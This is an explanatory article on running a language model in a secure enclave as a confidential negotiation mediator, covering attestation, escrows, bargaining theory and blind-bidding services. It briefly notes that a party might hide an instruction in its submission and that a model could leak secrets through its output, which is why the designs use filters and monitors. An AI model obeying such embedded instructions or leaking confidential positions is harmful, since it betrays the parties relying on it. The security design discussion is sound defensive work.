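# Using a language model in a secure enclave as a confidential negotiation mediator

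## The proposal and the ideas it rests on

A negotiation mediator is a third party who helps others reach an agreement without having a stake in it. A confidential mediator hears privately from each side what it would accept, and passes on only what all sides have allowed. Since 2025, researchers have proposed giving this job to a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, because it can process positions written in ordinary prose. The model would run in a secure enclave, an isolated region of a processor that can prove to outsiders what software it is running and whose contents even the machine's owner should be unable to read. Each party would submit its confidential position, and the only output would be a "yes" or "no" on whether a deal exists.

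The proposal can have three kinds of problems. Some limits apply to any mediator, however honest and clever. The hardware may leak confidential information. The model may also misread a party's position or follow an instruction that the party has hidden in it.

### Why negotiators hide their limits

Suppose a seller will take no less than $80 for a machine and a buyer will pay no more than $100. These are their reservation values, the worst terms each would accept. The prices from $80 to $100 make up the zone of possible agreement, the terms that every party would accept rather than walk away. A sale anywhere in the zone leaves both better off. But a buyer who admits to $100 will probably pay $100, since the seller then has no reason to ask for less. So the buyer offers $70, the seller asks $110, and each waits for the other to move. They often settle somewhere in between, but sometimes they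 give up and lose a deal that both wanted.

The problem is worse in lawsuits. Gertner and Miller point out in *Settlement Escrows* (a 1994 working paper, published in the Journal of Legal Studies in 1995) that a plaintiff's offer exposes the plaintiff's own limit and also changes the defendant's. A plaintiff who would settle for little presumably knows that the case is weak, and the defendant will pay less to settle a weak case. By contrast, a worker who reveals what she could earn elsewhere weakens her bargaining position but doesn't change what her work is worth to the employer. In litigation both sides are pricing the same thing, the likely verdict, so any reasonable offer is evidence about it. Lawyers know this and often resist being the first to name a figure.

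### Escrows

Gertner and Miller propose a settlement escrow as a remedy. Each side gives a cash offer to an agent, such as the clerk of the court. If the defendant offers more than the plaintiff demands, the court imposes a settlement at the midpoint. If not, the agent reveals neither the size of the offers nor whether anyone made one.

Keeping failed offers secret makes a reasonable offer safer. A defendant who offers a derisory sum and hears nothing can't infer how strong the plaintiff's case is, because no plaintiff would have accepted so little. Gertner and Miller concede that the protection is incomplete. If a defendant offers a sum that a plaintiff with a weak case would have accepted, and hears nothing, the defendant will conclude that the plaintiff's case is strong. Plaintiffs therefore still gain by holding out, though less than in open bargaining. The parties can also bargain in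 the usual way before and after using the escrow.

An escrow cannot find a zone of agreement if none exists. A plaintiff who expects to win $100,000 at trial and spend $10,000 on it will want at least $90,000 to settle. A defendant who has the same costs but expects to lose only $60,000 will pay at most $70,000. Their expectations differ by $40,000, which is more than their combined costs of $20,000, so they go to court whether or not they use an escrow.

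Ayres and Unkovic (2012), in *Information Escrows*, treat the device as one kind of information escrow, in which someone deposits information with an agent who releases it only to named recipients and only under conditions fixed beforehand. For example, a victim of harassment might lodge a complaint that goes to the authorities only once a second person has accused the same man. For bargaining, they use a scheme that Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson analysed in 1983, in which the buyer and seller submit sealed bids and a third party announces a trade only if the bids overlap. If the buyer bids $100 and the seller bids $80, they trade at $90.

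Settlement escrows have had mixed results. Ayres and Unkovic report laboratory experiments by Linda Babcock and Claudia Landeo, with students at Carnegie Mellon University, in which having the option of an escrow made bargaining substantially more efficient. The company Cybersettle, which runs sealed bidding over several rounds, claimed on its website to have handled more than 250,000 cases, but it is unclear how many of those disputes would have settled anyway. Nebraska offered an escrow to all district court litigants whose disputes were only about money. Litigants deposited 252 offers before the state dropped the programme in 2004, but only one case settled through it, apparently because the other side seldom submitted an offer. The problem there seems to have been participation rather than secrecy, and any mediator would also need all the parties to take part.

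In all these schemes the agent has almost nothing to decide. It compares two numbers or matches two names, a job Ayres and Unkovic call largely ministerial. A clerk can do this, but the schemes can't handle a position such as "we would wait, but only if our rivals wait too and we trust whoever does the testing", because someone has to judge whether it fits with what the others wrote. A human mediator can make that judgment, but the parties then have to trust the mediator's discretion and impartiality, and have no good way of checking either.

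Cryptography removes the need for a trusted person when a question can be stated exactly. In 1982, Andrew Yao showed how two millionaires could find out which of them is richer without revealing their fortunes to each other or anyone else. Secure multi-party computation generalizes this, letting parties jointly compute a function of their private inputs if they can write it as a precise calculation. Nobody knows how to do that for open-ended questions about prose. In *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference*, Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues (2025) argue that a capable model could serve as the trusted third party for such questions. The model reads the parties' private text, and the enclave means they don't have to take its confidentiality on trust.

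### Enclaves, measurement and attestation

On an ordinary rented server, whoever controls the operating system can read the memory of any program running on it. An enclave, or trusted execution environment (TEE), blocks that access in hardware. Its memory is encrypted, and the program inside exchanges data with the rest of the machine only through a few defined interfaces. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (Duddu and He, 2026) gives Intel's SGX and TDX and AMD's SEV as examples, and notes that the big cloud providers now rent out enclaves with support for graphics processors, which large models need to run at a tolerable speed. The slowdown from using an enclave seems modest. *Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) cites a figure of no more than 7% on Nvidia's Hopper chips.

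This secrecy is of little use unless the parties can tell the agreed program from one that forwards everything to a rival. The hardware therefore measures the software by computing a hash, a short string of fixed length that changes if even one character of the software changes. If the measurement also covers the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how the model behaves, the parties can detect a substituted model too.

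Attestation is the signed report of that fingerprint. In Duddu and He's notation, slightly simplified, it is

σ = Sign(Hash(code), nonce)

where the signing key is a secret that never leaves the hardware, and the nonce is a random number that the checking party has only just chosen. The party verifies the signature with a matching public key and then compares the hash with one that it has computed from its own copy of the software. A valid signature shows that a genuine enclave issued the statement, the hash shows which program is inside, and the nonce rules out a recording of some earlier, honest run.

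A party that relies on the enclave and its attestation doesn't have to trust the machine's owner, so in principle one of the negotiators could host the mediator. The party still has to trust the chip's manufacturer, whose keys back the attestation signature. It also has to study the software, because attestation identifies a program but doesn't show whether the program is any good. The enclave is designed to prevent the machine's owner from reading its contents, but researchers have extracted secrets from enclaves by observing timing and patterns of memory access.

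### A session from start to finish

With these parts in hand, a negotiation would run roughly as follows.

1. The parties settle the rules. Shumailov and colleagues list four things to agree on: the model, the prompt (the written instructions that the model receives), the form that inputs may take, and the outputs that may leave. For a negotiation the prompt has to contain the deal function, the rule that says for any set of true positions whether a deal exists. The model has to be one whose weights the parties can obtain, because nobody can recognise the fingerprint of a thing they have never held.

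2. The host starts the enclave, and each party checks the attestation for itself. In the same exchange the party and the enclave derive a temporary encryption key that only the two of them share. Biderman, Narayan and Ré (2025), in *Mind the Trust Gap*, describe this handshake for one person's private chat with a model on a remote Nvidia H100. With several parties, each would open a channel of its own.

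3. Each party encrypts its submission and sends it. The submission may be a number, a list of conditions or a whole document. The host handles only scrambled text, and a signature and nonce on each message let the enclave detect tampering or replay.

4. The enclave decrypts the submissions, inserts them into the agreed prompt and runs the model, which processes all the positions together.

5. A filter, a short piece of conventional code, inspects the result. It releases "yes" or "no" and blocks anything else. Shumailov and colleagues would put the filter in a separate enclave. Some such check is necessary because a model in a perfectly sealed box can still give secrets away in its answer. Duddu and He, whose system replies in free text, had to retrain the model and add a monitor to prevent this; two permitted words leave far less room for it.

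6. The enclave erases the submissions and everything that the model computed from them, so that nothing carries over to the next session. On the graphics processors of early 2025, according to Shumailov and colleagues, this took measures as crude as switching the power off and on again.

The mediator's "yes" doesn't bind the parties. It indicates that acceptable terms exist but doesn't reveal them, so someone still has to draft an agreement, and each party has to check the draft against its own interests before signing. This check, called ratification, should catch most false deals, where the mediator answers "yes" although no acceptable terms exist. It can't catch missed deals, where the mediator wrongly answers "no", because the negotiation ends before anyone drafts an agreement.

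### Neutral mediators and delegated agents

In the session just described, one model processes every position as a neutral mediator, acting for none of the parties. Much of the recent writing about models in enclaves instead describes each party sending in its own agent to bargain with the others. *NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) works out the economics of such a scheme for an inventor and an investor, with the enclave deleting the session if either agent walks out. *Facilitating Agreements without Information Disclosure* (Bires, 2025) has two parties' models hold a full conversation and report only a limited part of it to the parties.

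A party with a delegated agent can choose the model and instruct it in secret, but may get a worse deal if the other side's agent bargains better. Parties that use a neutral mediator need not worry about being outbargained inside the enclave. However, they have to agree on one model, and if that model has a blind spot, the answer is wrong for all of them.

The number of models does not determine whether an arrangement is neutral mediation or bargaining by proxy. Shumailov and colleagues imagine several research groups that want to know whether they are working on the same question. Each group submits a list of its projects, several models confer inside the enclave, and the only output is a true-or-false answer. This is closer to neutral mediation because a third party supplies the models and the groups agree on the instructions.

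### Who has proposed it, and for what

That coordination problem among academics is the paper's closest example to a negotiation. Its other examples include a regulator who checks how a business stores passwords and a landlord who wants to know about damage. Schlegel and Sun treat the enclave as a way for a player to commit to forgetting what it has learned, and they apply the idea to more ambitious settings, from corporate negotiation to military intelligence. Their work is game theory, as is that of Stephenson and colleagues. Duddu and He claim to be the first to design and implement what Shumailov and colleagues had sketched, but their motivating cases concern suspicious bank accounts and patients' records, where the parties want to learn a fact and have nothing to bargain over.

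The closest proposal for AI developers and states is *Auditor in a box*, a post about a model in an enclave that answers agreed questions about a company's private data. The parties have to settle what the box should do and what happens when it is wrong. The post observes that these problems are the same whether METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, is auditing a friendly laboratory or two nation-states distrust each other. Much of the machinery could also serve for negotiation, although an audit is meant to establish whether something is true and a negotiation whether several parties' wishes are compatible.

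AI developers may soon have a use for the second kind of question. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called on the industry to slow the development of its most capable systems until safety research catches up, and the heads of OpenAI and SpaceX joined him the same day. A firm in that position might well want to know whether a joint delay is possible before it reveals how long it would wait. The law is a separate obstacle. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, a law firm's guide to such arrangements, warns that a pact between competitors to slow down may count as an agreement to restrict output under the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute. Regulators would presumably ask more questions about a pact arranged through a secret channel.

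### Three firms and a delay

An invented case makes the mediator's task concrete. Firms A, B and C are each about to launch a competing product, and consider holding it back until an outside tester has examined it. Their true positions are these:

- A accepts a delay of up to three months if at least one rival joins.
- B accepts up to six months if both rivals join and the tester is not a government.
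- C accepts up to two months if the tester is a government or university laboratory.

None of them wants to say so openly. If B admits it could wait half a year, the others may guess its product is not ready, just as a defendant draws conclusions from a plaintiff's modest demand.

The right answer is "yes", because a deal exists that all three would accept. B rules out a government tester and C rules out a private company, which leaves a university. The longest delay all three will accept is two months, the smallest of their limits. So a university tester with a delay of up to two months satisfies everyone.

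That answer depends on a deal function that requires all three firms to agree. If a pact between two firms also counts, A and C can agree without B, and they would also accept a government tester. If C instead insists on a government laboratory, B and C can no longer both be satisfied, so the right answer is "no" under the first rule but still "yes" under the second. The firms have to choose between the rules before anyone submits anything. An escrow that compared only the three time limits would report two months in all these cases and would not detect the disagreement over the tester.

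A short program could handle conditions stated this precisely. The language model is needed when the firms write in ordinary paragraphs with undefined terms. For example, B might say that it will not let "the state" inspect its product, when the only candidate inspector is a public university laboratory funded by ministry grants. If B would accept that laboratory but the model classes it as a government body, the mediator answers "no" and the firms miss a deal. If B would refuse the laboratory but the model allows it, the mediator reports a deal that B would not accept.

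## What even a perfect mediator would reveal and could not settle

If the model never misread a clause, the enclave never leaked and no party hid an instruction in its submission, the system would be an ideal mediator, an imagined third party that computes the deal function without error and reveals only the answer. It would still answer only the question the parties asked, using whatever figures they chose to submit, and each party would learn something about the others from the answer.

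### Defining a deal

For a single price the deal function is easy to write. If s is the least the seller will take and b is the most the buyer will pay, then

D(s, b) = yes if b ≥ s, and no otherwise.

When parties negotiate several issues at once, they compare packages instead of prices. A package x fixes every term; for the three firms it would fix the length of the delay and the choice of tester. Let X be the set of packages on the table, uᵢ(x) what package x is worth to party i, and rᵢ what party i gets by walking away. Then

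D = yes if some x in X has uᵢ(x) ≥ rᵢ for every party i, and no otherwise.

The parties still have to decide who counts as "every party" and what X contains. In the three-firm case, the answer could depend on whether a pact between only two of the firms counts. If smaller pacts count, the parties must list the coalitions that qualify, and the answer is "yes" if the members of any listed coalition can agree on a package. The parties must also decide who hears the answer. If all three firms receive the same "yes", B can't tell whether it is part of the deal or its two rivals have made one without it.

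The contents of X matter just as much. Suppose C insists on a government laboratory but would drop that demand if paid $5 million, and B would pay $6 million to keep the government out. A three-way deal then exists if the packages may include payments between the firms, but not otherwise.

Both formulas also assume that hearing the answer doesn't change a party's limit. In a lawsuit, a "yes" can change it, just as an open offer can. If a defendant would pay up to $70,000 and the plaintiff would take $65,000, the mediator correctly answers "yes", but the defendant may then decide that the plaintiff's case is weak and refuse to pay more than $60,000, so the deal is lost before the lawyers can draft it. Economists call such values interdependent, because one side's information changes what the deal is worth to the other. With private values, such as what a machine would earn in the buyer's own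 factory, nothing the other side knows would change a party's limit.

### What one answer reveals

Take a seller whose minimum is $60 and who thinks the buyer's maximum is equally likely to be anywhere from $0 to $100. After a "yes" the seller knows that the buyer's limit is at least $60, and after a "no" that it is below $60. Information theory measures this gain in bits, where one bit is what a person learns from a question with two equally likely answers. Since the chance of a "yes" is 0.4, the answer carries on average

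−0.4 log₂ 0.4 − 0.6 log₂ 0.6 ≈ 0.97 bits.

A yes-or-no answer can carry at most one bit, so this is close to the maximum. The buyer learns about the seller's limit in the same way.

The mediator's answer may reveal only one bit on average, but a negotiator may care more about how much it helps the other side guess a secret. In *Optimal Accuracy-Privacy Trade-Off for Secure Multi-Party Computations*, Ah-Fat and Huth (2018) also consider the chance of guessing a secret in one try, and a broader measure that gives credit for guesses close enough to be useful. If the buyer's limit is a whole number of dollars from 1 to 100, the mediator's answer raises the seller's chance of guessing it exactly from 1% to 2%, and of guessing within $10 of it from 21% to 42%. The second increase probably matters more, since a seller who knows the buyer's limit to within $10 can bargain much harder.

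The seller can draw these conclusions from its own figure and the answer alone, however the answer was produced, so a better enclave can't reduce this leakage. Ah-Fat and Huth study secure multi-party computation, a field whose specialists call the leakage "acceptable" and mostly leave it out of their analysis. Their later paper, *Scalable Information-Flow Analysis of Secure Three-Party Affine Computations* (2019), points out that it is equally present when a trusted third party collects the inputs or when the parties feed them into secure hardware.

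Adding a third party makes the mediator's answer reveal less about each party's decision. Suppose A proposes a pact that needs the consent of both B and C, and thinks each is as likely to accept as to refuse. If the answer is "yes", A learns that both accepted. If it is "no", A learns only that at least one refused, and the chance that B refused rises from a half to two-thirds. On average, the answer gives A about 0.31 bits of information about B's decision, compared with one bit if B were the only other party. But this protection disappears if A and C share what they know. If C accepted and the answer is "no", they can be sure that B refused. Ah-Fat and Huth's model allows for such collusion by treating the colluding parties as one attacker.

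The parties can reduce the leak only by having the mediator compute something else. Ah-Fat and Huth propose slightly distorting the agreed function, choosing the distortion that gives the most privacy for a given loss of accuracy. For instance, if the mediator reversed one answer in ten at random, the seller in the example would learn roughly 0.51 bits instead of 0.97. This is a serious drawback in a negotiation, because it deliberately adds false deals and missed deals. Differential privacy, a widely used technique for hiding individuals in a database, fits even less well. It makes the result nearly insensitive to any one person's data, but each of two negotiators supplies half the data, so such a result would be of little use.

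### Repeated runs

A party that may rerun the mediator with different figures can learn far more. Suppose the buyer's limit is $75 and the buyer submits it honestly each time. The seller first submits $51 and gets a "yes", so the limit is between $51 and $100. The seller then submits $76 and gets a "no", which leaves $51 to $75. Submitting $64, $70, $73, $74 and $75 gets a "yes" each time, so the seller knows that the limit is exactly $75. By halving the range this way, the seller can find any whole-dollar limit between $1 and $100 in seven runs, because seven yes-or-no answers can distinguish 128 cases, while six can distinguish only 64.

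Erasing the submissions after each session doesn't help, since the seller keeps its own record of the answers. The attack also works on terms other than price. Firm A could submit a position that accepts anything except a private tester, then one that accepts anything except a university, and so work out its rivals' conditions clause by clause. Limiting the number of runs is the obvious safeguard, but even in a single run a party can choose its submission for what the answer will reveal. For example, a seller who wants to know whether the buyer can afford $90 can claim that $90 is its minimum.

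### Why parties misreport

Curiosity is one reason to submit a false figure, but the more important one is profit. Let the seller's true minimum be $20, let the buyer's limit again be equally likely to be anywhere from $0 to $100, and suppose that after a "yes" the seller charges the figure it reported. If it reports r, the buyer can afford r with probability (100 − r)/100, and the seller then gains r − 20. Its expected gain is therefore

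(r − 20)(100 − r)/100.

An honest report of $20 earns the seller nothing, because selling at that price leaves it no better off than not selling. The seller's average gain is largest at r = 60, halfway between 20 and 100, where it gains $40 with probability 0.4, or $16 on average.

Because of the exaggeration, any buyer whose limit lies between $20 and $60 now gets a "no", which blocks half the sales that would have made both sides better off. The two parties' average combined gain falls from $32 to $24, of which the buyer gets $8. A more accurate model wouldn't prevent these missed deals, because the mediator has computed the right answer from a false figure.

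If the mediator answers only "yes" or "no" and the parties settle the price afterwards, the temptation to misreport is weaker but still there. A seller who would accept $20 but claims $60 and gets a "yes" knows that the buyer can pay at least $60, and can hold out for that much. With an honest report, the seller would know only that the buyer can pay at least $20.

If the parties fix the price before they submit anything, neither gains by lying. At a fixed price of $50, the seller says whether it would sell and the buyer says whether it would buy. However, a seller with a minimum of $20 and a buyer with a limit of $45 then miss a deal. When both limits are equally likely to be anywhere from $0 to $100, a price of $50 captures three-quarters of the possible gains on average. More generally, McAfee (2007) showed in *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms* that a fixed price can capture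 at least half the possible gains if the seller's median cost is below the buyer's median value.

### The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem

*Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (Myerson and Satterthwaite, 1983) proves that, under quite ordinary conditions, no set of rules can get honest reports without losing some deals.

In their model one seller owns a single indivisible object and one buyer wants it. Each knows what the object is worth to itself but sees the other's value as a random draw from a known range, independent of its own, in which every value is possible. The two ranges overlap, so nobody can be sure in advance whether a sale makes sense. Both traders care only about their expected gain in money. Myerson and Satterthwaite then ask for a procedure with these properties:

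- Each trader, knowing its own value, expects to do at least as well by taking part as by staying away.
- The buyer pays exactly what the seller receives, so no outsider has to put in money.
- The object changes hands whenever the buyer values it more, and only then.

The theorem is that no procedure has all three properties when the traders act in their own interest. It applies to sealed bids, months of haggling, and the use of an ideal mediator before haggling over the price.

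The proof covers every procedure at once by using an imaginary confidential mediator. In an equilibrium of a bargaining game, neither trader could do better by changing its own strategy alone. For any such equilibrium, a mediator could ask each trader in confidence for its true value, work out what a trader with that value would have done in the original game, and carry out the result. If a trader could gain by lying to the mediator, it could also have gained in the original game by acting as though its value were different, so the game would not have been in equilibrium. Every equilibrium of every game therefore has an equivalent in which the traders tell a mediator the truth. Because of this result, called the revelation principle, Myerson and Satterthwaite only had to examine mediators with whom neither trader can gain by lying.

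Such a mediator runs short of money. One way to make honesty pay is to charge the buyer the seller's reported figure and to pay the seller the buyer's. A trader's own report then affects whether a sale takes place but not the price it faces, so it has no reason to shade the figure. But if the seller's value is $20 and the buyer's is $60, the buyer pays $20, the seller receives $60, and someone else has to find the missing $40. Other payment rules can shrink the shortfall in some cases, but they can't remove it. Myerson and Satterthwaite show that the smallest subsidy that would make efficient trade possible is

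∫ F(t)(1 − G(t)) dt,

where F(t) is the chance that the seller's value is below t, G(t) is the chance that the buyer's is below t, and the integral runs from the buyer's lowest possible value to the seller's highest. If both values are equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, the subsidy is 1/6. The expected gain from trade is also 1/6, so an outsider would have to pay in as much as the trade creates.

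### Splitting the difference

The theorem leaves open how close a real procedure can come. Chatterjee and Samuelson (1983), in *Bargaining under Incomplete Information*, analysed the sealed-bid scheme that Ayres and Unkovic later took up, with trade at the midpoint of overlapping bids. When both values are equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, it has an equilibrium in which

- a seller with value s demands (2/3)s + 1/4, and
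- a buyer with value b offers (2/3)b + 1/12.

The seller's rule balances a higher price against lost sales. No buyer offers more than 3/4. If the seller raises its demand a slightly, the price rises by half the increase in every sale that still goes through, which means every sale where the buyer offers between a and 3/4. But the seller loses the sales to buyers whose offers were right at a, each of which was worth a − s. The gain equals the loss when a − s = (3/4 − a)/2, and solving for a gives the rule above. The buyer similarly balances a lower price against lost purchases.

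The two formulas imply that the offer meets the demand only when b exceeds s by at least 1/4. A seller with a value of 0.20 demands about 0.38 and a buyer with a value of 0.40 offers 0.35, so they don't trade, although both would have gained at a price of 0.30. Over all possible pairs, the traders miss about 44% of the sales worth making. The missed sales are the least valuable ones, so the expected gain is still 9/64, about 84% of the possible 1/6. Myerson and Satterthwaite prove that no procedure with voluntary participation and no subsidy achieves a higher expected gain in this case.

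Real bargainers seem to come fairly close to these strategies, though the scheme has many other equilibria, some very poor. For instance, if every seller demands 1 and every buyer offers 0, nobody trades, and neither side can gain by changing its bid alone. But in the eight experiments of *The Sealed Bid Mechanism*, participants captured a large share of the available gains and bid roughly in line with Chatterjee and Samuelson's formulas. *Strategic Play and Adaptive Learning in the Sealed-Bid Bargaining Mechanism* (1998) also reports good agreement with the theory over 50 rounds of bargaining, in settings where the theory calls for much exaggeration.

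The revelation principle implies that there is also an honest version, in which the mediator asks for true values, approves a sale only if b − s is at least 1/4, and sets the price at (s + b + 1/2)/3. The traders do exactly as well as before and no longer have to work out how much to exaggerate. But this mediator sets the price as well as announcing whether there is a deal, and it has to refuse some pairs of traders who could have reached one. Its refusals must also be final, because traders who expect to keep bargaining afterwards have a reason to exaggerate again.

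Ratification, by contrast, seems not to reduce efficiency further. Myerson and Satterthwaite require only that each trader expects to gain on average, so a procedure could sometimes leave a trader worse off. With ratification, a party can refuse any deal that would hurt it. *Ex ante efficient, ex post individually rational trade* shows that a procedure can generally give traders this stronger protection and be just as efficient.

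The mediator's own interests also affect the outcome. Suppose the traders can deal only through a broker that sets the terms to maximise its profit. In the same example, Myerson and Satterthwaite find that the broker allows a sale only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 1/2. The total expected gain falls to 1/12, and the broker keeps half of it. Parties who let a company run their mediator should therefore examine how the company makes money as well as its software.

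### Where the theorem does not apply

The theorem doesn't apply to some negotiations because its assumptions don't hold. If the seller's value is certainly below $40 and the buyer's certainly above $60, a price of $50 always works. Myerson and Satterthwaite also give an example in which the seller's value is 1 or 4 and the buyer's is 0 or 3, each with probability one half. Selling at a price of 2 whenever both are willing then captures every worthwhile trade and gives nobody a reason to lie. This no longer works if every value in between has even a small chance of occurring, so the exception helps only when each side's value is one of a few known possibilities.

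*Efficient Bilateral Trade* drops the assumption that a dollar is worth the same to a trader with or without the object, and finds natural examples in which efficient trade is possible. A textbook chapter, *Myerson-Satterthwaite Theorem*, notes that the result can also change when the traders' private information is correlated or when they trade a divisible quantity instead of a single object. Both exceptions could matter to the three firms, who probably have similar information about the market and are bargaining over a delay that can be any length.

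For bargains over several issues the most recent extension is by Figueroa and Skreta (2026), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading*. Two parties negotiate over two different assets and can pay each other money. Each has a private value for the first asset, for the second, and for the pair. The assets are complements if the pair is worth more than the two separately, and substitutes if it is worth less. Whether efficient trade is possible depends on this and on who owns the assets at the start:

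| | One party owns both assets | Each party owns one asset |
|---|---|---|
| Complements | Impossible | Possible |
| Substitutes | Possible | Impossible |

"Possible" here means that efficient trade can be achieved for some distributions of values, and "impossible" that it can't be for any.

Suppose two companies each own one of two patents that are useful mainly together. A single patent is worth at most $10 million to its owner, and the pair is worth at least $50 million to either company. Both know that one of them should own the pair, but not which one. The buyer gains enough from completing the pair to cover both the price the other company needs to sell and the rewards needed to get honest reports from both companies. If one company already owns both patents, it could be efficient either to sell the pair or to keep it, so the pair is effectively a single object and the original theorem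 applies again.

The result for substitutes depends on Figueroa and Skreta's less obvious assumption that a second asset can be a burden, as when a patent carries maintenance fees or a licence brings compliance duties. An owner of both may then be glad to give one up, and so be easier to persuade to negotiate. The paper covers only two parties and two assets, so it doesn't directly address three firms negotiating a delay. But it gives negotiators a reason to put linked issues before the mediator together, because a bargain that is impossible on one issue alone may be possible when two are combined.

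### What a confidential mediator can improve

So far, the ideal mediator has only achieved what the parties could have achieved by playing a well-designed game. When the parties' values are interdependent, the mediator can do better than direct talks because it can use what one party tells it without passing all of it on.

*Mediation and Peace* (Hörner, Morelli and Squintani, 2015) models a dispute between two countries over a prize they could share. Each country is either strong or weak, and only it knows which. War destroys part of the prize, but a strong country that fights a weak one still expects more than half of its original value. A strong country will therefore refuse an even split if it knows its opponent is weak, and a weak country has good reason to pretend to be strong. The mediator hears from each side separately, as Henry Kissinger did in his Middle East shuttle diplomacy,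 and then proposes a division that either side may reject.

Casella, Friedman and Perez Archila (2020), in *Mediating Conflict in the Lab*, tested a version with convenient numbers. The prize is worth 100 and war shrinks it to 70. Two equally matched countries that fight get 35 each, while a strong country that fights a weak one takes all 70. If each side is equally likely to be strong or weak, the best mediator follows these rules:

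| Reports received | What the mediator does |
|---|---|
| Both weak | Proposes 50–50 |
| One strong, one weak | Proposes 70–30 for the strong side with probability 5/8, otherwise 50–50 |
| Both strong | Proposes 50–50 with probability 1/2, otherwise breaks off, and war follows |

When a strong country receives a proposal of 50–50, its opponent has a 3/7 chance of being weak, provided everyone has been honest. Fighting would bring the strong country 70 against a weak opponent and 35 against a strong one, an average of 50, so it has no reason to refuse. It would have fought if it had known that the opponent was weak. A weak country can therefore admit its weakness to the mediator and still sometimes get an even split from a stronger one. On average it gets 43.75 whether it admits to being weak or pretends to be strong, so it gains nothing by lying.

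Under these rules, war breaks out only when both sides are strong and the mediator ends the talks, so peace holds 87.5% of the time. If the two sides instead tell each other the truth directly, a strong country always knows when its opponent is weak and insists on 70. Talks between two strong countries must then fail 80% of the time to deter bluffing, so the chance of peace is at most 80%. The mediator also does as well as an arbitrator who could enforce a decision once the parties had agreed to take part, which is encouraging for an enclave whose answers are not binding.

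However, according to Casella and colleagues, with these payoffs the mediator can beat direct talks only if the chance that a country is strong lies between about 40% and 57%. Below that range direct talks can do just as well, and above it both sides would accept an even split without exchanging information. Hörner and colleagues note that Mark Fey and Kristopher Ramsay found no benefit from a mediator when each side's private information concerned its own cost of war, which is a private value. The buyer and seller of the machine are in a similar position. The three firms may be closer to the two countries, because a firm's willingness to wait is a clue to how far along its product is, which affects how much a delay is worth to its rivals.

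The mediator must also be able to propose terms, so the scheme wouldn't work with a filter that releases only "yes" or "no". It must also break off some talks that could have succeeded. An even split would satisfy two strong countries that have both reported honestly, but if the mediator always proposed it in such cases, every weak country would claim to be strong. Hörner and colleagues concede that a mediator who can't commit to breaking off talks may do no better than direct talks. A human mediator would find it hard to walk away from two parties who are ready to agree. A program in an enclave would follow its rule, and attestation would let the parties check that rule beforehand, though they could still get around it by starting a new session.

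The laboratory results are less encouraging. Casella and colleagues ran 12 sessions with 12 participants each, most of them students at Columbia University and Barnard College. In one part of each session, a computer acted as mediator, following the best rules, which stayed on display throughout. This is the closest any test of mediation theory comes to a mediator whose program everyone can inspect, although the computer read only short fixed messages. Confidentiality made people more honest. When strong and weak were equally likely, players in the weak role admitted it 31% of the time in direct talks and 57% of the time to the computer. When only a third of players were strong, the figures were 30% and 64%. But peace was no more frequent than in direct talks, and well below the predicted rate.

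Part of the explanation is that the same rules have several equilibria, some with much more lying and more war. Even the best one can break down after a small amount of lying. If one weak player in ten pretends to be strong, a strong player who receives an even split has slightly more reason to think the opponent is weak, and can expect about 50.3 from fighting instead of 50. War is then the better choice for the strong player, and a weak opponent who would have received 50 gets nothing.

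## Simpler ways to find out whether a deal exists

When a buyer and a seller disagree only about the price, a mediator only has to compare two numbers. People have done this confidentially for decades, first through a third person and later through websites and cryptography. These methods are cheaper than a language model and less likely to get the answer wrong, so the case for using a model depends on which negotiations they can't handle.

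### Court clerks and bidding websites

In 1995 a trial lawyer named Charles Brofman was trying to settle an insurance claim. The other side demanded $1 million, and although both lawyers knew the case was worth far less, neither would name a realistic figure. According to Government Technology's *Virtual Arbitration*, each of them wrote down his bottom line and handed it to a court clerk. The clerk would give a thumbs-up if the figures were within a few thousand dollars of each other, and destroy the papers if they weren't. He gave the thumbs-up, and the lawyers split a difference of no more than $1,000.

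Both lawyers had to trust the clerk to keep quiet. Brofman and a partner then founded Cybersettle to do the same thing online. According to Pinsent Masons' *On-line mediator settles $12.5 million dispute*, the insurer enters three offers and the claimant's lawyer enters three demands. The system compares them in order, one pair at a time, and settles the case at the midpoint of the first pair in which the offer exceeds the demand. With offers of $40,000, $50,000 and $60,000 against demands of $70,000, $55,000 and $48,000, the case settles on the third pair and the claimant receives $54,000.

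Early on, the system also settled cases in which the figures did not meet but were within 30% or $5,000 of each other, according to Canadian Underwriter's *Cybersettle.com online in Canada*. A rule like this produces more settlements, but it can hold a party to a sum worse than the limit it entered, so parties who know the rule have a reason to enter a tougher limit.

New York City, which faces about 24,000 claims a year, began a trial of the service in 2004. Michael Aaronson of the city comptroller's office told Government Technology that the city had been reluctant to reveal its top figure before a lawsuit, because that figure would become the starting point if the claim went to litigation. In about 90 days, the trial produced 200 settlements averaging a little over $11,000, while similar claims that went to litigation cost about $27,500. The city counted the difference as a saving, but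 the claims that settle early may be the weaker ones. Westfair Online later reported the company's own count of over 180,000 claims handled and $1.2 billion in settlements, or roughly $6,700 per claim.

Participation was a problem here, as it had been for Nebraska's escrow. Claimants' lawyers responded to almost half of the offers the other side made online, an improvement on earlier years, according to Claims Journal's *Cybersettle Reaches 100,000th Transaction* (2004). Brofman said that about 60% of the cases entered settled within 60 days. The two figures are hard to reconcile unless many cases received several offers, or the 60% leaves out cases in which the other lawyer never replied.

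Cybersettle lets the parties try again as often as they like. In the $12.5 million case, a product liability dispute, the first three rounds failed, and the lawyers resubmitted the case twice the next day before it settled. Repeated attempts are less risky here than with a mediator whose "yes" doesn't bind the parties. On Cybersettle, the case settles as soon as an offer and a demand cross, so a party can't learn that a deal exists and then use that knowledge to keep bargaining.

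The method extends to several parties, but not to terms other than money. According to PropertyCasualty360 (2007), Cybersettle's version 6.0 let several defendants make a single offer to the claimant while bidding separately over how to divide it. In the Pinsent Masons article, John MacKenzie, a lawyer at the firm, said that complex claims would not suit a simple blind auction. The article gives the performance of a specific obligation as an example of where lawyers need more control.

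Even so, blind bidding has been unusual among online services because it does more than carry messages. In *Case Studies*, written for Britain's Civil Justice Council, Ross and Silver gave their early impression that almost every other service in live use was a platform for discussion, such as a chat room or a forum. Blind-bidding software was still in use in 2019, when it helped resolve a small claim over unpaid training fees, as infolaw's *Smart settlement* describes.

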